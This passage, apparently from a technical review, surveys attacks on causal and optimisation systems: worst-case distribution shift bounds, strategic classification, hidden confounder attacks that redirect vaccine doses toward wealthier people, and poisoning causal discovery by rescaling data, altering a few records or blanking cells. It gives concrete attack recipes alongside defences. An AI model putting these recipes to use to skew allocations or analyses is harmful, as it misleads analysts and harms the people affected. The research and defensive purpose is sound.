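| Car model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Driving history and car model | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Car model and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Driving history is the simplest case. It has no effect on medical costs in the network, so the share of expensive customers stays at 7.2% when customers hide their history. But the classifier predicts low costs for everyone whose driving history is blank, regardless of age and car. If all customers hide theirs, the insurer misses every expensive one, and the upper bound is the exact worst case.

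Cushioning works differently because it isn't an input to the classifier and doesn't affect any of the inputs. If customers choose cars with worse cushioning, the insurer receives the same records and makes the same predictions, but those predictions become less accurate because more crashes lead to serious injuries. Up to 12.9% of customers then have high costs, and the insurer misses up to 6.1%.

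As with the recession that made borrowers default more often, the problem doesn't show up in the inputs. The insurer would learn of it only when the claims arrived, unless it started collecting data on cushioning.

Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't require a motive, so it covers accidental changes as well as attacks. Customers have no obvious reason to make their own cars more dangerous, but a manufacturer that saved money on padding would have the same effect. This makes the analysis useful for risk assessment, but the worst case may be one that no realistic attacker would choose.

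All the figures for interventions are upper bounds. If the network is right and only these three mechanisms change, the insurer can't miss a share larger than 13.9%. This isn't a forecast, and the true worst case may be lower. For car model and cushioning together, the lower bound of 11.8% in the previous table suggests that 13.0% is close to the true worst case.

### Gaming and real improvement

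The opening example assumed that the driving class doesn't make anyone safer. Suppose instead that it turns half of the high-risk drivers who take it into safe ones. With 20% enrolment, 9% of all drivers are costly, including 1% that the insurer misses. With full enrolment, only 5% are costly, but the insurer misses all of them. Full enrolment therefore makes the roads safer, but the classifier makes more mistakes.

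Research on strategic classification studies how people respond to a published decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which an institution chooses a classifier and people then spend money or effort changing their features to get a better result. It treats these changes as gaming, which gives people an unintended advantage without necessarily breaking any rules.

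Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use counterfactuals to separate gaming from improvement. They measure the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = average true outcome after people respond − average true outcome before

If I(f) is positive, the classifier encourages improvement; otherwise, they say it encourages gaming. In the example above, full enrolment raises the share of low-cost drivers from 91% to 95%, so the discount encourages improvement even though the insurer's predictions get worse.

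Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy produces better engineers if contributing builds skill, but if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, applicants will spend time on projects without becoming more skilled. Both explanations can fit the same hiring data.

A tempting shortcut is to check whether the classifier uses only causes of the outcome. Miller and colleagues show that this isn't reliable, using a model that matches the earlier one of income, savings and net worth, without inheritance. Suppose a bank rewards net worth alone, which is an effect of savings. Let a be the amount by which a customer raises income and b the amount by which they raise net worth, and let the effort cost

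½a² − ½ab + ⅝b²

Because of the middle term, raising net worth and income together takes less effort. If the customer's reward is b, the best response is to raise net worth by 1 and income by ½. Savings then rise by ½, because income causes savings. The bank has encouraged real saving by rewarding net worth, which is one of its effects. Without the middle term, the customer would only inflate net worth, and savings wouldn't change. The outcome depends on what people find easy to change as well as on the causal graph.

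Their main theorem shows that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that encourage improvement can also work out the direction of causal links. Suppose we know that income and savings are directly linked but not which causes the other. We can ask the designer for a classifier that improves savings when people can change only their income. Such a classifier exists if income causes savings. If savings cause income, changing income can't affect savings, so the designer has to report failure. With one such request per link, we can work out the direction of every link in the causal graph.

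Observational data often can't determine these directions, so no method can always design good incentives from such data alone. The theorem assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the effect's average value. This assumption holds in models with additive noise under the faithfulness condition. Miller and colleagues add that the task isn't impossible. An institution can run experiments or rely on what it already knows about the causes.

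### Classifiers that expect people to adapt

According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), earlier causal work on strategic classification focused almost entirely on improvement rather than on whether the classifier stays accurate. Several newer papers cover both.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that account for applicants' improvement. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants. Those with a score of 0 have a 50% chance of repaying, and the chance rises with the score. Anyone will raise their score by up to 1 if that gets them a loan.

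- A bank that ignores adaptation sets the threshold at 0.
- A bank that regards all adaptation as cosmetic sets it at 1, so that only people who started at 0 or above can reach it.
- A bank that expects real improvement chooses a threshold somewhere from 0 to 1.

The third bank doesn't need to be as strict as the second, because someone who starts at −0.1 and works up to 0.9 is then more likely than not to repay. Shrivastava and colleagues prove this ordering of the thresholds for a single feature. They also find that if the bank can't work out the third threshold, the second is a better substitute than the first.

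The argument assumes that people who reach a score of 0.9 repay as often as people who had that score all along. This is reasonable for skills or qualifications but fails for features that are only effects of the outcome, the way net worth is an effect of savings. Shrivastava and colleagues accept this assumption because sorting features into causes and effects takes knowledge that institutions often lack. Institutions can't test the assumption with data from before the classifier is in use.

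In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) assume the bank does know the causes. In their setting, a hidden confounder, such as family background, affects both repayment and a feature like education, which doesn't itself affect repayment. Suppose people from wealthy families repay if their income is at least 1, and others repay if it is at least 3. Then everyone defaults below 1 and everyone repays from 3 upwards, but in between, repayment depends on family background, which the bank can't observe.

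If applicants are willing to raise their income by 2, the bank can avoid all errors by approving only incomes of 3 or more. Everyone who starts at 1 or above moves up to 3 and repays, while everyone below 1 stays where they are and is correctly rejected. The rule also works if applicants are willing to raise their income by more than 2. If they will raise it by only 1, the bank wrongly rejects people from wealthy families with incomes between 1 and 2. Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the outcome is uncertain only within a limited range and people are willing to move out of that range.

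When repayment is partly random at every income, no rule can avoid all errors, but the expected loss of the best classifier that uses only causes stays below a fixed limit however much people adapt. The expected loss of a classifier that also uses education has no such limit, because applicants can collect qualifications until education no longer indicates family background as it once did. In simulations, the most accurate classifier gave education some weight when people could adapt only a little, and ignored it once they could adapt enough.

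Strict rules also hurt some applicants. Someone with an income of 1 and a wealthy family would have repaid anyway but now has to triple their income to get a loan. Góis and colleagues prove that applicants who care only about approval lose, on average, when a bank starts to anticipate their behaviour. Applicants can gain overall if defaulting would hurt them enough, because stricter rules keep people from taking loans they can't repay.

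An institution may also not want to encourage every feature that causes the outcome. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) makes this point in a study of features that affect each other, as diet affects cholesterol.

These models assume that people want approval for themselves, whereas interventional robustness assumes an attacker who wants the classifier to fail. A strategic model gives more realistic predictions if its costs are right. The worst-case bound requires the full causal network but no assumptions about costs or motives.

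### What limits the guarantees, and what later methods relax

Wang and colleagues' method works only with discrete variables, so an analyst must sort incomes or ages into bands. It also requires a known graph and exact probabilities in every table the attacker can't change. The arithmetic circuit must be small enough to build, and in the worst case its size grows exponentially with how densely the variables are connected.

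The classifiers in their tests had between 3 and 16 inputs. For the liver disease network, with 12 inputs, imposing the ordering that the upper bound requires increased the circuit from 8 million connections to 123 million. Building the larger circuit took 73 seconds, and the analyst could then reuse it for any set of attacker variables. The full ordering was too demanding for Andes, so the team imposed it only where the attacker could intervene. An image classifier with thousands of pixels as inputs is far beyond this range.

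Wijk and colleagues allow each probability in a table to be an interval instead of an exact value. The interval might reflect uncertainty from a small sample or a limit on what an attacker can do. If the insurer is sure that no more than half of high-risk drivers will take the class, the bound on missed drivers falls from 10% to 5%. The original method could only treat a table as fixed or as completely open to change.

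They tested the method on 960 benchmark problems. For the 768 that an exact method could solve, the upper bound was too high by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Computing it took 2 milliseconds, plus 6 to build the circuit, compared with 626 for the exact method. On the other 192, the exact method ran out of memory, and theirs was the only method tested that could give a guarantee. The bounds were looser for the 70-variable liver disease network, where the lower and upper bounds were 9 percentage points apart on average. The method still requires discrete variables and a known graph.

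*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) allows continuous variables and models only the mechanisms that might change. In exchange, it estimates the worst case without guaranteeing it. In the main example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the hospital changes its testing policy, a test order becomes stronger or weaker evidence of disease.

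They represent the change as a shift δ in the log-odds of testing. A shift of −2 reduces testing to 27% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. For a small shift, they approximate the model's average loss by a quadratic:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gδ + ½hδ²

The slope g is the average covariance between the loss and testing among patients with the same values of the variables that determine testing. If the model does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones, g is positive and more testing increases the loss. The curvature h comes from a similar covariance. Both can be estimated from existing data. Standard algorithms can then quickly find the worst shift of a given size, even when many mechanisms change at once.

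Thams and colleagues also tested a network that predicts gender from computer-generated photographs of faces. They could adjust 31 parameters that control how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick appear. The worst shift they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In the case they examined closely, it did more damage than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The shift made baldness more common among older women and less common among men, which suggests that the network relied on baldness to recognise men. Allowing shifts four times as large reduced accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points.

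The quadratic approximation becomes less accurate as shifts grow, and it may miss a more harmful shift. For the shifts it did find, it predicted an average accuracy of 86.3%, about one percentage point too low. The method can change how often attributes occur together but not how a face with given attributes looks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who alters the camera.

The need for a known graph is harder to remove. Thams and colleagues' calculations still run if the assumed causes are wrong, but may then find a worst shift that no real change could produce. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) instead certifies only those effects of an intervention that are the same in all causal models that fit the data. This works if the correct model is among the candidates. In one experiment where it wasn't, 12% of the certificates were invalid.

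## What can an attacker do with a variable the model leaves out?

The attacks covered so far cause a model to make wrong predictions. A hidden confounder attack instead targets an optimiser and harms a variable that its objective leaves out. Zečević and colleagues introduced the attack in 2021 and published a revised account in 2024. They built it for linear programs, which are among the simplest and most widely used optimisation problems.

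### Linear programs

A linear program chooses the numbers x that maximise a weighted sum, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums:

maximise w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

In a matching problem, each x is 1 if a particular worker gets a particular job and 0 otherwise. The weights w measure how well each worker suits each job, and the constraints require that every worker gets one job and every job gets one worker. A vaccination plan has much the same form, with people as the workers and appointments as the jobs.

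The constraints enclose a region with flat sides. If a best solution exists, at least one lies at a corner of the region. Small changes to the weights usually leave the same corner best, but when two corners tie, a small change can move the solution from one to the other.

Zečević and colleagues first tried to apply the usual definition of an adversarial example, treating the weights as the image, the solver as the classifier, and the optimal solution as the label. A tiny change to the weights can then change the "label" completely. But they decided that this wasn't an attack in any interesting sense, because anyone can see that a classifier is wrong to label a dog a washing machine, but nobody expects a solver to choose one matching over another of equal value.

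A planner who cares only about the objective has no reason to prefer one equally good plan over another, but the people in the plan may. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can fill all three places in four ways. Under their default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always admitted the three applicants who weren't twins, without any attacker changing the data.

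### One vaccine slot

According to Zečević and colleagues, a variable missing from the data can distinguish between the solutions. Suppose a planner has one dose left and gives it to whoever has the higher score for medical need, but has no data on wealth.

| Person | True score | Altered score | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.69 | 20 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 90 |

The program maximises 0.70x_A + 0.69x_B with x_A + x_B = 1, so A gets the dose. An attacker who lowers A's score by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.01 sends the dose to B. The true objective falls from 0.70 to 0.69, but the planner doesn't see the drop because the altered program's optimum is also 0.70. The recipient's wealth, which the model leaves out, goes from 20 to 90.

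The attacker has to know who is wealthy, have a rough idea of the scores, and be able to change them. Keeping the scoring model secret may not help much. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, attackers using a simple linear model could closely approximate the cost predictions of two nonlinear models.

The attack also works only when the true scores are close. If B's true score were 0.40, the attacker would have to move each score by more than 0.15. In general, if no score moves by more than ε, each reassigned dose lowers the true objective by at most 2ε, and only people whose true scores are within 2ε of each other can trade places.

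This limits the damage in a large population. If 1,000 people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there are 300 doses, the cut-off is 0.70. With changes of up to 0.01, the attacker can replace the people between 0.70 and 0.71 with those between 0.69 and 0.70, which redirects about 10 of the 300 doses.

Coarse scores are much more vulnerable. Suppose the planner has 250 doses and rounds each person's need to one of ten levels, with 100 people at each level. The top two levels get 200 doses, which leaves 50 for the 100 people tied at the third. By making the smallest possible change to the scores, an attacker can choose who gets those 50 doses, a fifth of the total, without lowering the true objective at all.

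### The theorem and its proof

Formally, a dataset D comes from an SCM M, and the planner uses a function φ to turn the data into weights, w = φ(D). Zečević and colleagues call φ integral if some subset of the weights is enough to recover each data point. They have in mind problems like matching, where each person has their own weights, and route planning, where each stretch of road has its own.

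They then call φ prone to hidden confounder attacks if there is a function h that assigns a number to each optimal solution and meets three conditions:

- It depends only on the values of C for the people or roads that the solution selects, where C is a hidden confounder of M.
- It is injective, meaning that no two optimal solutions get the same number.
- For some altered weights ŵ, the solver's new solution gets a different number from the original one.

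For the single dose, h is the recipient's wealth. For a whole vaccination plan, they use the recipients' total wealth.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that some set of weights close to w has more than one optimal solution. Assumption 2 is that the solver returns a different solution for the altered weights ŵ = w + ε∇F, where F is some function whose gradient tells the attacker which way to push. Given both, the theorem states that for any integral φ:

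M is causally insufficient ⟺ φ is prone to hidden confounder attacks

The left side means that M has a hidden confounder. The proof from left to right goes as follows:

1. Let C be a hidden confounder. It isn't among the model's variables, so the planner computed the weights without it.
2. Take a larger model that includes C and look up its value for each person. Because φ is integral, the solution identifies the people it selects, and we can combine their values into h.
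3. By Assumption 1, there are several optimal solutions to choose from nearby. By Assumption 2, the altered weights lead the solver to a different one.
4. Since h is injective, the two solutions get different numbers.

From right to left, the proof is one line: the attack exploits a hidden confounder by definition, so there must be one.

### What the proof relies on

The argument depends mostly on Assumption 2, which supposes that the attacker's change alters the solution. That is the very thing a sceptic would want proved. The definition also doesn't require ŵ to be close to w, the objective to stay nearly the same, or the result to be worse. The single-dose example is alarming because it happens to have these three features.

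Attacks on a real optimiser's inputs don't always do much damage. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked the electricity price forecasts that a factory uses to schedule production. The schedule comes from a linear program with the forecast prices as its weights. One attack maximised the forecast error, while another aimed to invert the day's prices so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first produced forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more. The first mostly moved all the prices up or down together, which hardly affects which hours are cheapest. When the attacks were small enough to go undetected, flexible scheduling kept about 90% of its financial advantage.

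These attacks target the objective itself, so they aren't hidden confounder attacks. But they show that whether a perturbation changes the solution depends as much on its direction as on its size. The same is true of the vaccine planner, where adding 0.1 to everybody's score wouldn't change the solution.

A more basic problem is that the proof never uses the assumption that C is a common cause. It requires only that the planner left out some variable that has a value for each person. Suppose wealth had no effect on health or priority. The model would then be causally sufficient, and according to the theorem no attack would exist. Yet A would still have a score of 0.70 and wealth of 20, B would have a score of 0.69 and wealth of 90, and the same change of 0.01 would send the dose to B.

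Confounding can even limit the attacker's choices. If wealth and scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of wealth among people with equal scores is only 80% of that in the whole population. With no correlation it is 100%, so the attacker has a wider spread of wealth to choose from.

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a similar attack that doesn't involve a hidden confounder. The attack targets algorithms that learn from feedback which option to pick. An attacker who corrupts the feedback can make these algorithms treat options unfairly with little effect on overall performance, so a monitor that tracks only performance would miss the attack.

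The injectivity condition is too strict for the examples. If two vaccine recipients swap appointments, the matching changes but total wealth stays the same, so total wealth isn't injective when both matchings are optimal. Integrality has a similar problem, because you can't recover either health or priority from a score of 0.70 that combines them.

Both conditions are easy to relax. The function h only has to take different values at the original and new solutions, and the attacker only has to know which weight belongs to whom. The claim then becomes that if a small change to the inputs can move a solver between two solutions that differ on an omitted variable, someone who knows that variable can exploit it. This claim is sound, but it doesn't establish that vulnerability to the attack is equivalent to causal insufficiency.

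### Vaccines, road tolls and solar panels

For the vaccine example, Zečević and colleagues generated synthetic data on health, priority and wealth, then hid wealth from the planner. A solver's output jumps between corners, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker can't use it to choose a direction. To get around this, they added random noise to the weights, solved the program repeatedly and averaged the solutions. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each score, for example, A would win the single dose in about 50.6% of draws, and that share changes smoothly as the scores change.

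The experiment used 15 draws and an attack step of 0.01. The altered weights and the plan's value stayed close to the originals, while the doses shifted visibly towards wealthier people. Because this is a single synthetic population, built to show that the attack is possible, we can't infer from it how common such vulnerabilities are in real plans.

The second example is a self-driving car that travels from New York to San Francisco by the route with the lowest tolls. After small changes to the recorded tolls, it goes through Canada, at about the same reported cost but with far higher CO2 emissions. Zečević and colleagues call emissions the hidden confounder, but emissions don't determine tolls. A road's length might affect both tolls and emissions, which would make length the confounder. The attack works whether or not emissions are the confounder, as the proof would lead us to expect.

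The claim of equal cost is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the true toll of the American route with the altered toll of the Canadian one. Suppose the American route costs $100 and the Canadian route costs $104, and the attacker takes $5 off the recorded Canadian tolls. The planner reports $99 for the Canadian route, but the car's owner pays $104.

Work on route planning suggests that such attacks are possible even on optimisers without usable gradients, contrary to a conjecture by Zečević and colleagues. *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (2021) studies an attacker who wants to make one particular path the shortest and can increase road weights within a fixed budget. It treats the attacker's problem as a linear program, which an algorithm can solve to any desired precision in polynomial time. An attacker who knows each route's emissions could target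 the most polluting route that the budget allows.

The third example is the most realistic but the least convincing. Its model has more than 40,000 constraints and plans a household's solar panels, battery and electricity purchases for every hour of a year. The attack lowers the price of solar panels in the objective.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the price of solar | 0.005 | 0.001 |
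| Solar capacity (kW) | 1.76 | 7.15 |
| Battery capacity (kWh) | 2.45 | 4.78 |
| Electricity bought (kWh) | 1,743 | 1,013 |
| Reported total cost (€) | 597 | 468 |
| Total cost at the original solar price (€) | 597 | about 754 |

The last row is calculated from the published figures, which are consistent with panels costing €50 per kW before the attack and €10 after it, and the battery costing €30 per kWh throughout.

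The change is only 0.004, but it cuts the price by 80%. The reported cost falls by 22%, and if the new price is false, the household pays 26% more than it needed to. The objective changes substantially whether or not the new price is real. Buying four times as many panels when they seem to cost a fifth as much is a normal response to price.

The harmful effect on the omitted variable is also hypothetical. Zečević and colleagues suggest that more panels could lead to more fires or installer injuries, but they measured neither. They had no SCM for this problem and describe the attack as an approximation. The program isn't integral, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

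Few papers seem to follow up directly on the attack. Zečević, Busch and colleagues went on to study the link between linear programs and causal models instead. *Finding Structure and Causality in Linear Programs* (2022) treats the solver itself as a structural equation.

### Is it pointless to ask for a defence?

Zečević and colleagues call the question of how to defend against these attacks "ill-posed". Every model leaves something out, and by their theorem, omitting any common cause makes an attack possible. This is a persuasive argument against perfect defences, even without the equivalence. It doesn't rule out making the attack harder, smaller or easier to notice, because the theorem concerns only whether an attack exists.

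Omitting a variable does not always do harm. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a review of methods that use a causal graph to search for good interventions, hid a confounder from two of them. One method did worse on one of the benchmarks, but on a healthcare benchmark both sometimes matched or slightly beat their results with full information. These tests did not include an attacker, and the review describes robustness to hidden confounding as an open question.

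Protecting the optimiser against errors in its inputs does little to stop a hidden confounder attack, because these methods protect the objective, which the attack barely changes. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) picks the decision with the best worst-case cost when predictions may be off, and *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) trains a route planner on costs that an adversary has already tampered with. If the vaccine planner allows for an error of 0.01 in each altered score, the worst cases are 0.68 for A and 0.69 for B, so B still gets the dose.

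### Adding the missing variable

If the planner suspects that wealth matters, it can collect wealth data and add a constraint, such as a cap on the recipients' average wealth. With a cap of 50, B can't receive the single dose, regardless of the scores. The attacker then has to find another omitted variable.

A constraint on an overall average can also hide unequal treatment within subgroups. *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026) gives the example of a university with two departments that must treat two groups of applicants equally on average. The larger department, with two thirds of the applicants, admits half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. The smaller one admits nobody from group 0 and everyone from group 1. The 50-point gap favouring group 0 and the 100-point gap favouring group 1 cancel when weighted by department size. Similarly, a vaccination plan could meet a national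 cap on average wealth while favouring the rich within some districts. Separate caps for each district would prevent that, but they would lower the objective and require more data.

### Checking the near-optimal solutions

An attacker who makes small changes can only reach solutions that are nearly optimal, so a planner can examine those in advance. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these solutions can differ. Its example maximises x₁ over a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (99, 100). The optimum is (100, 1), but accepting a value of x₁ that is 1% lower allows (99, 100), where x₂ is a hundred times larger. If x₂ is a benefit that the objective omits, the planner could get a hundred times more of it by giving up 1% of x₁. If x₂ is pollution, an attacker can multiply it by a hundred by giving it a weight of just over 0.01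 in the objective.

A planner who can measure the omitted variable can run the check by solving two more linear programs. One finds the highest total wealth among plans whose objective is within, say, 0.01 of the best, and the other finds the lowest. For the single dose, the range is 20 to 90. A wide range means that the scores don't determine who benefits. The check also works on the altered scores, where it shows that the chosen recipient is the wealthiest among the near-optimal plans.

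If nobody knows which variable is missing, people have to look through the alternatives themselves, as energy planners already do. *The optimal is not always the best* (de Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues) assessed the environmental impacts of 260 near-optimal energy systems for Portugal in 2050 and found that some outperformed the cheapest one.

A sample of alternatives can miss the one that matters. *ORACLE* (2025) reports that existing search methods left significant areas unexplored in a model of the Swiss energy system. Its method approximates the whole near-optimal set from inside and outside until the gap between the two approximations is below a chosen tolerance, but one step becomes very slow. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) reduced that step from more than eight hours to at most seven seconds in a model of the European electricity system. The guarantee covers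 only the quantities the analyst chooses to track, which in the *G-ORACLE* test were the capacities of eight technologies. An omitted variable that depends on something other than those quantities, such as plant locations, could still vary unnoticed.

A planner can use a lottery to limit the attack without identifying the missing variable. In the school example, Demeulemeester and colleagues would admit the three single applicants 40% of the time and each of the other three combinations 20% of the time, so every child has a 60% chance. Their method can also include solutions slightly below the optimum. If the vaccine planner draws lots among everyone within 0.02 of the top score, A and B each have a 50% chance of the dose before and after the attack, and the expected objective falls by 0.005. An attacker might still push someone from just below the limit into the draw, but that person would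 get only a chance of the dose.

### Bounding a hidden confounder

Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find out how strong a variable that may be missing from their model would have to be to change their conclusions. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. The analyst sets a limit Γ on the strength of hidden confounding, then computes the lowest and highest causal effects compatible with both the data and the limit. Raising Γ widens the interval between them. Each new value of Γ used to require a fresh calculation, but the paper introduces a network that estimates the bounds in a single pass.

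The marginal sensitivity model, one of the most common versions, limits how far the hidden variable can shift the odds that a person receives a treatment. With a limit of 2, the variable can at most double or halve the odds implied by the recorded data. Someone whose recorded data imply a 50% chance of treatment could have a true chance anywhere from 33% to 67%.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains another approach, which reports a single number called the robustness value. This is the minimum strength a confounder would need to overturn a result. In the earlier model with family wealth, the analyst estimated the effect of an extra dollar of income at $1.50 when the true effect was $1. To reduce that estimate to zero, a hidden variable would have to account for about 79% of the variation in income and 79% of the variation in savings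 that income leaves unexplained. Family wealth accounts for 50% and 33%. So the analyst can be fairly confident that income raises savings, but not that the effect is $1.50.

Nobody can estimate the strength of an unobserved variable from the data alone, so someone has to judge which limit on that strength is plausible. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, describes comparing the hidden variable with observed ones, for instance by asking whether it could plausibly matter more than age does. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves policymakers to choose the limit based on their prior beliefs, but in a study of job training it also uses random assignment to the programme as a benchmark.

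Sensitivity analysis only partly addresses the attack, because it tests whether the optimiser's weights are right. In the single-dose example, the attack works even if the true scores are perfectly accurate. The analysis is more useful when the weights are estimates of causal effects, such as how much each person would benefit from a vaccine. If A's benefit lies between 0.65 and 0.75 and B's between 0.64 and 0.74, a difference of 0.01 is no reason to prefer either, and the planner can choose between them by lottery or another rule announced in advance.

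## How can an attacker corrupt what a system learns about causes?

A bank that wants to know whether income drives savings has to learn it from data, and whoever supplies the data can influence the answer. The supplier may want to remove an arrow from the learned causal graph, such as the one from its product to a disease, or add an arrow that could shift the blame to something else. People who rely on a reversed arrow will intervene on the wrong variable. For example, a government that believes savings raise income may subsidise savings accounts and then see no change in incomes.

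A wrong graph also distorts later estimates, even from sound data, because analysts use the graph to choose which variables to control for. In the earlier model with family wealth, an analyst whose graph lacks the arrow from wealth to savings won't control for wealth and will overestimate the effect of income. Some attackers distort the estimated effect size directly instead of corrupting the graph.

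### How algorithms learn a graph

The PC algorithm relies on tests of independence:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove a link if the two variables are independent, or become independent once some of the others are held fixed.
3. Look for two unlinked variables that share a neighbour and become dependent when its value is known. Point both arrows at the neighbour, as with savings, inheritance and net worth.
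4. Direct any remaining links whose direction follows from the arrows already drawn.

NOTEARS scores whole graphs instead. It predicts each variable from its parents with a linear formula and searches for the link strengths that minimise the total squared error. A penalty λ on the size of the links keeps the graph sparse. To rule out loops, it uses a smooth function that equals zero only for graphs without them, which lets a standard optimiser do the search.

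### Reversing an arrow by changing the units

The least-squares score has a weakness that shows up with two variables. NOTEARS can only predict a variable without parents by its average, so that variable adds its whole variance to the loss. Take the first model of income and savings, where income has variance 1 and savings equal income plus noise of variance 1. Ignoring the penalty, the losses are:

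| Unit of income | Loss for income → savings | Loss for savings → income |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| $500 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Switching to units of $500 doubles every income figure and quadruples the variance. The lower loss now belongs to the wrong graph, although nothing about income or savings has changed. For any two variables with correlation ρ,

loss(X → Y) − loss(Y → X) = ρ² (variance of X − variance of Y)

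so the score always picks the variable with the smaller recorded variance as the cause. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) reports the same pattern in a larger graph. As the variance of one variable doubled again and again, that variable went from sending arrows to receiving them. A nonlinear version of NOTEARS has the same problem.

*Tearing Apart NOTEARS* turns this into a targeted attack. The attacker picks a graph and rescales the columns so that every variable has a larger variance than its parents in that graph. In simulations with three variables and 10,000 records, an attacker who controlled all the data succeeded every time, whether the aim was to reverse a chain, turn it into a fork or make two arrows point to the same variable.

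But rescaling can't remove a dependence between variables. If the attacker rescales the data so that the two ends of a chain point at the middle, NOTEARS also adds an arrow between the ends, because they are still correlated. An analyst may notice the extra arrow.

Attackers who control only one end of a chain do much worse. Suppose income affects savings and savings affect net worth, with variances of 1, 2 and 3. Inflating the income column reverses the first arrow, but net worth still varies more than savings, so the second arrow stays the same. In the experiments, these attackers reversed the whole chain in at most 35% of cases. Larger scaling factors made this less likely, and it never happened with the strongest penalty on links.

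Standardising every column to variance 1 before running the algorithm undoes any rescaling and so blocks the attack. In the example above, both graphs then have a loss of 1.5, so NOTEARS has no basis for choosing between them. This is the correct result, because normally distributed data from a linear model can't identify the causal direction without further assumptions. Standardising also removes much of the method's apparent accuracy. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* credits Reisach and colleagues with observing that NOTEARS had done well on simulated benchmarks largely because variances there tend to grow from cause to effect.

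The original scale is informative if all the noise terms are known to have equal variance in the recorded units, as they do in this example. That knowledge has to come from outside the data, and an attacker who rescales a column makes the variances unequal.

Another remedy is to sum the logarithms of the error variances, as a likelihood score for normally distributed data does. Both graphs then score 0 in the original units, and rescaling income raises both scores by the same amount. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* leaves the search for a safer loss function to future work.

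### Poisoning the PC algorithm

Changing the units of the data doesn't affect the PC algorithm, because it relies on tests of independence, which doesn't depend on scale. But the algorithm is vulnerable because a handful of records can change the result of a single test. Experiments from 2018 used 10,000 simulated patients from the Chest Clinic network, a standard teaching example with eight yes-or-no variables about lung disease.

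| Change to the learned graph | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Remove the link between visiting Asia and tuberculosis | 3 altered |
| Link visiting Asia directly to "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 3 added |
| Link bronchitis to lung cancer | 13 added |
| Link smoking to shortness of breath | 74 added |
| Remove the link between smoking and lung cancer | 114 altered |

The first link is so fragile because few patients provide evidence for it. In the standard version of the network, 1% of patients have visited Asia and 5% of those have tuberculosis, so about five patients in 10,000 have both. If the two variables were unrelated, about one would. If an attacker alters three of the five records, only two such patients remain, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

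The number of records an attacker needs to add also depends on the kind of record. Linking smoking to shortness of breath took 74 additional records of smokers who were short of breath, but it would have taken 1,701 additional records of non-smokers who weren't.

These counts come from one small artificial network, and they are low partly because some of its links are weak. Removing a strong link between common conditions would take far more records.

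### Hiding values without changing any

Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) show in *Deception by Omission* that a data supplier can mislead a causal analysis by leaving values out, an attack they call adversarial missingness. It works even when every hospital or sensor signs its measurements cryptographically, so that nobody can alter or invent one without detection. Signatures don't prevent the attack because a blank cell needs no signature, and blanks are common in real datasets.

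In this threat model, a supplier has the complete data and passes it on with some cells blanked. The analyst fits a causal model to what remains, and an auditor may check the fitted model against independent data. To pass such a check, the supplier chooses a false model that is as close as possible to the true distribution but lacks the causal arrow the supplier wants to hide. The supplier then looks for a pattern of blanks that leads the analyst to that model, with few enough blanks that the analyst doesn't reject the data.

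The attack exploits an assumption called missing at random, which says that the chance a value is missing depends only on values that are visible. Most methods for incomplete data require this assumption or a stronger one. The supplier violates it by choosing which values to hide based on the values themselves.

The first construction uses rejection sampling, a standard way of making draws from one distribution look like draws from another. For each record x, the supplier computes the ratio of its probability under the false model to its probability under the true one, and leaves the relevant cells visible with probability

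ratio(x) / largest ratio over all records

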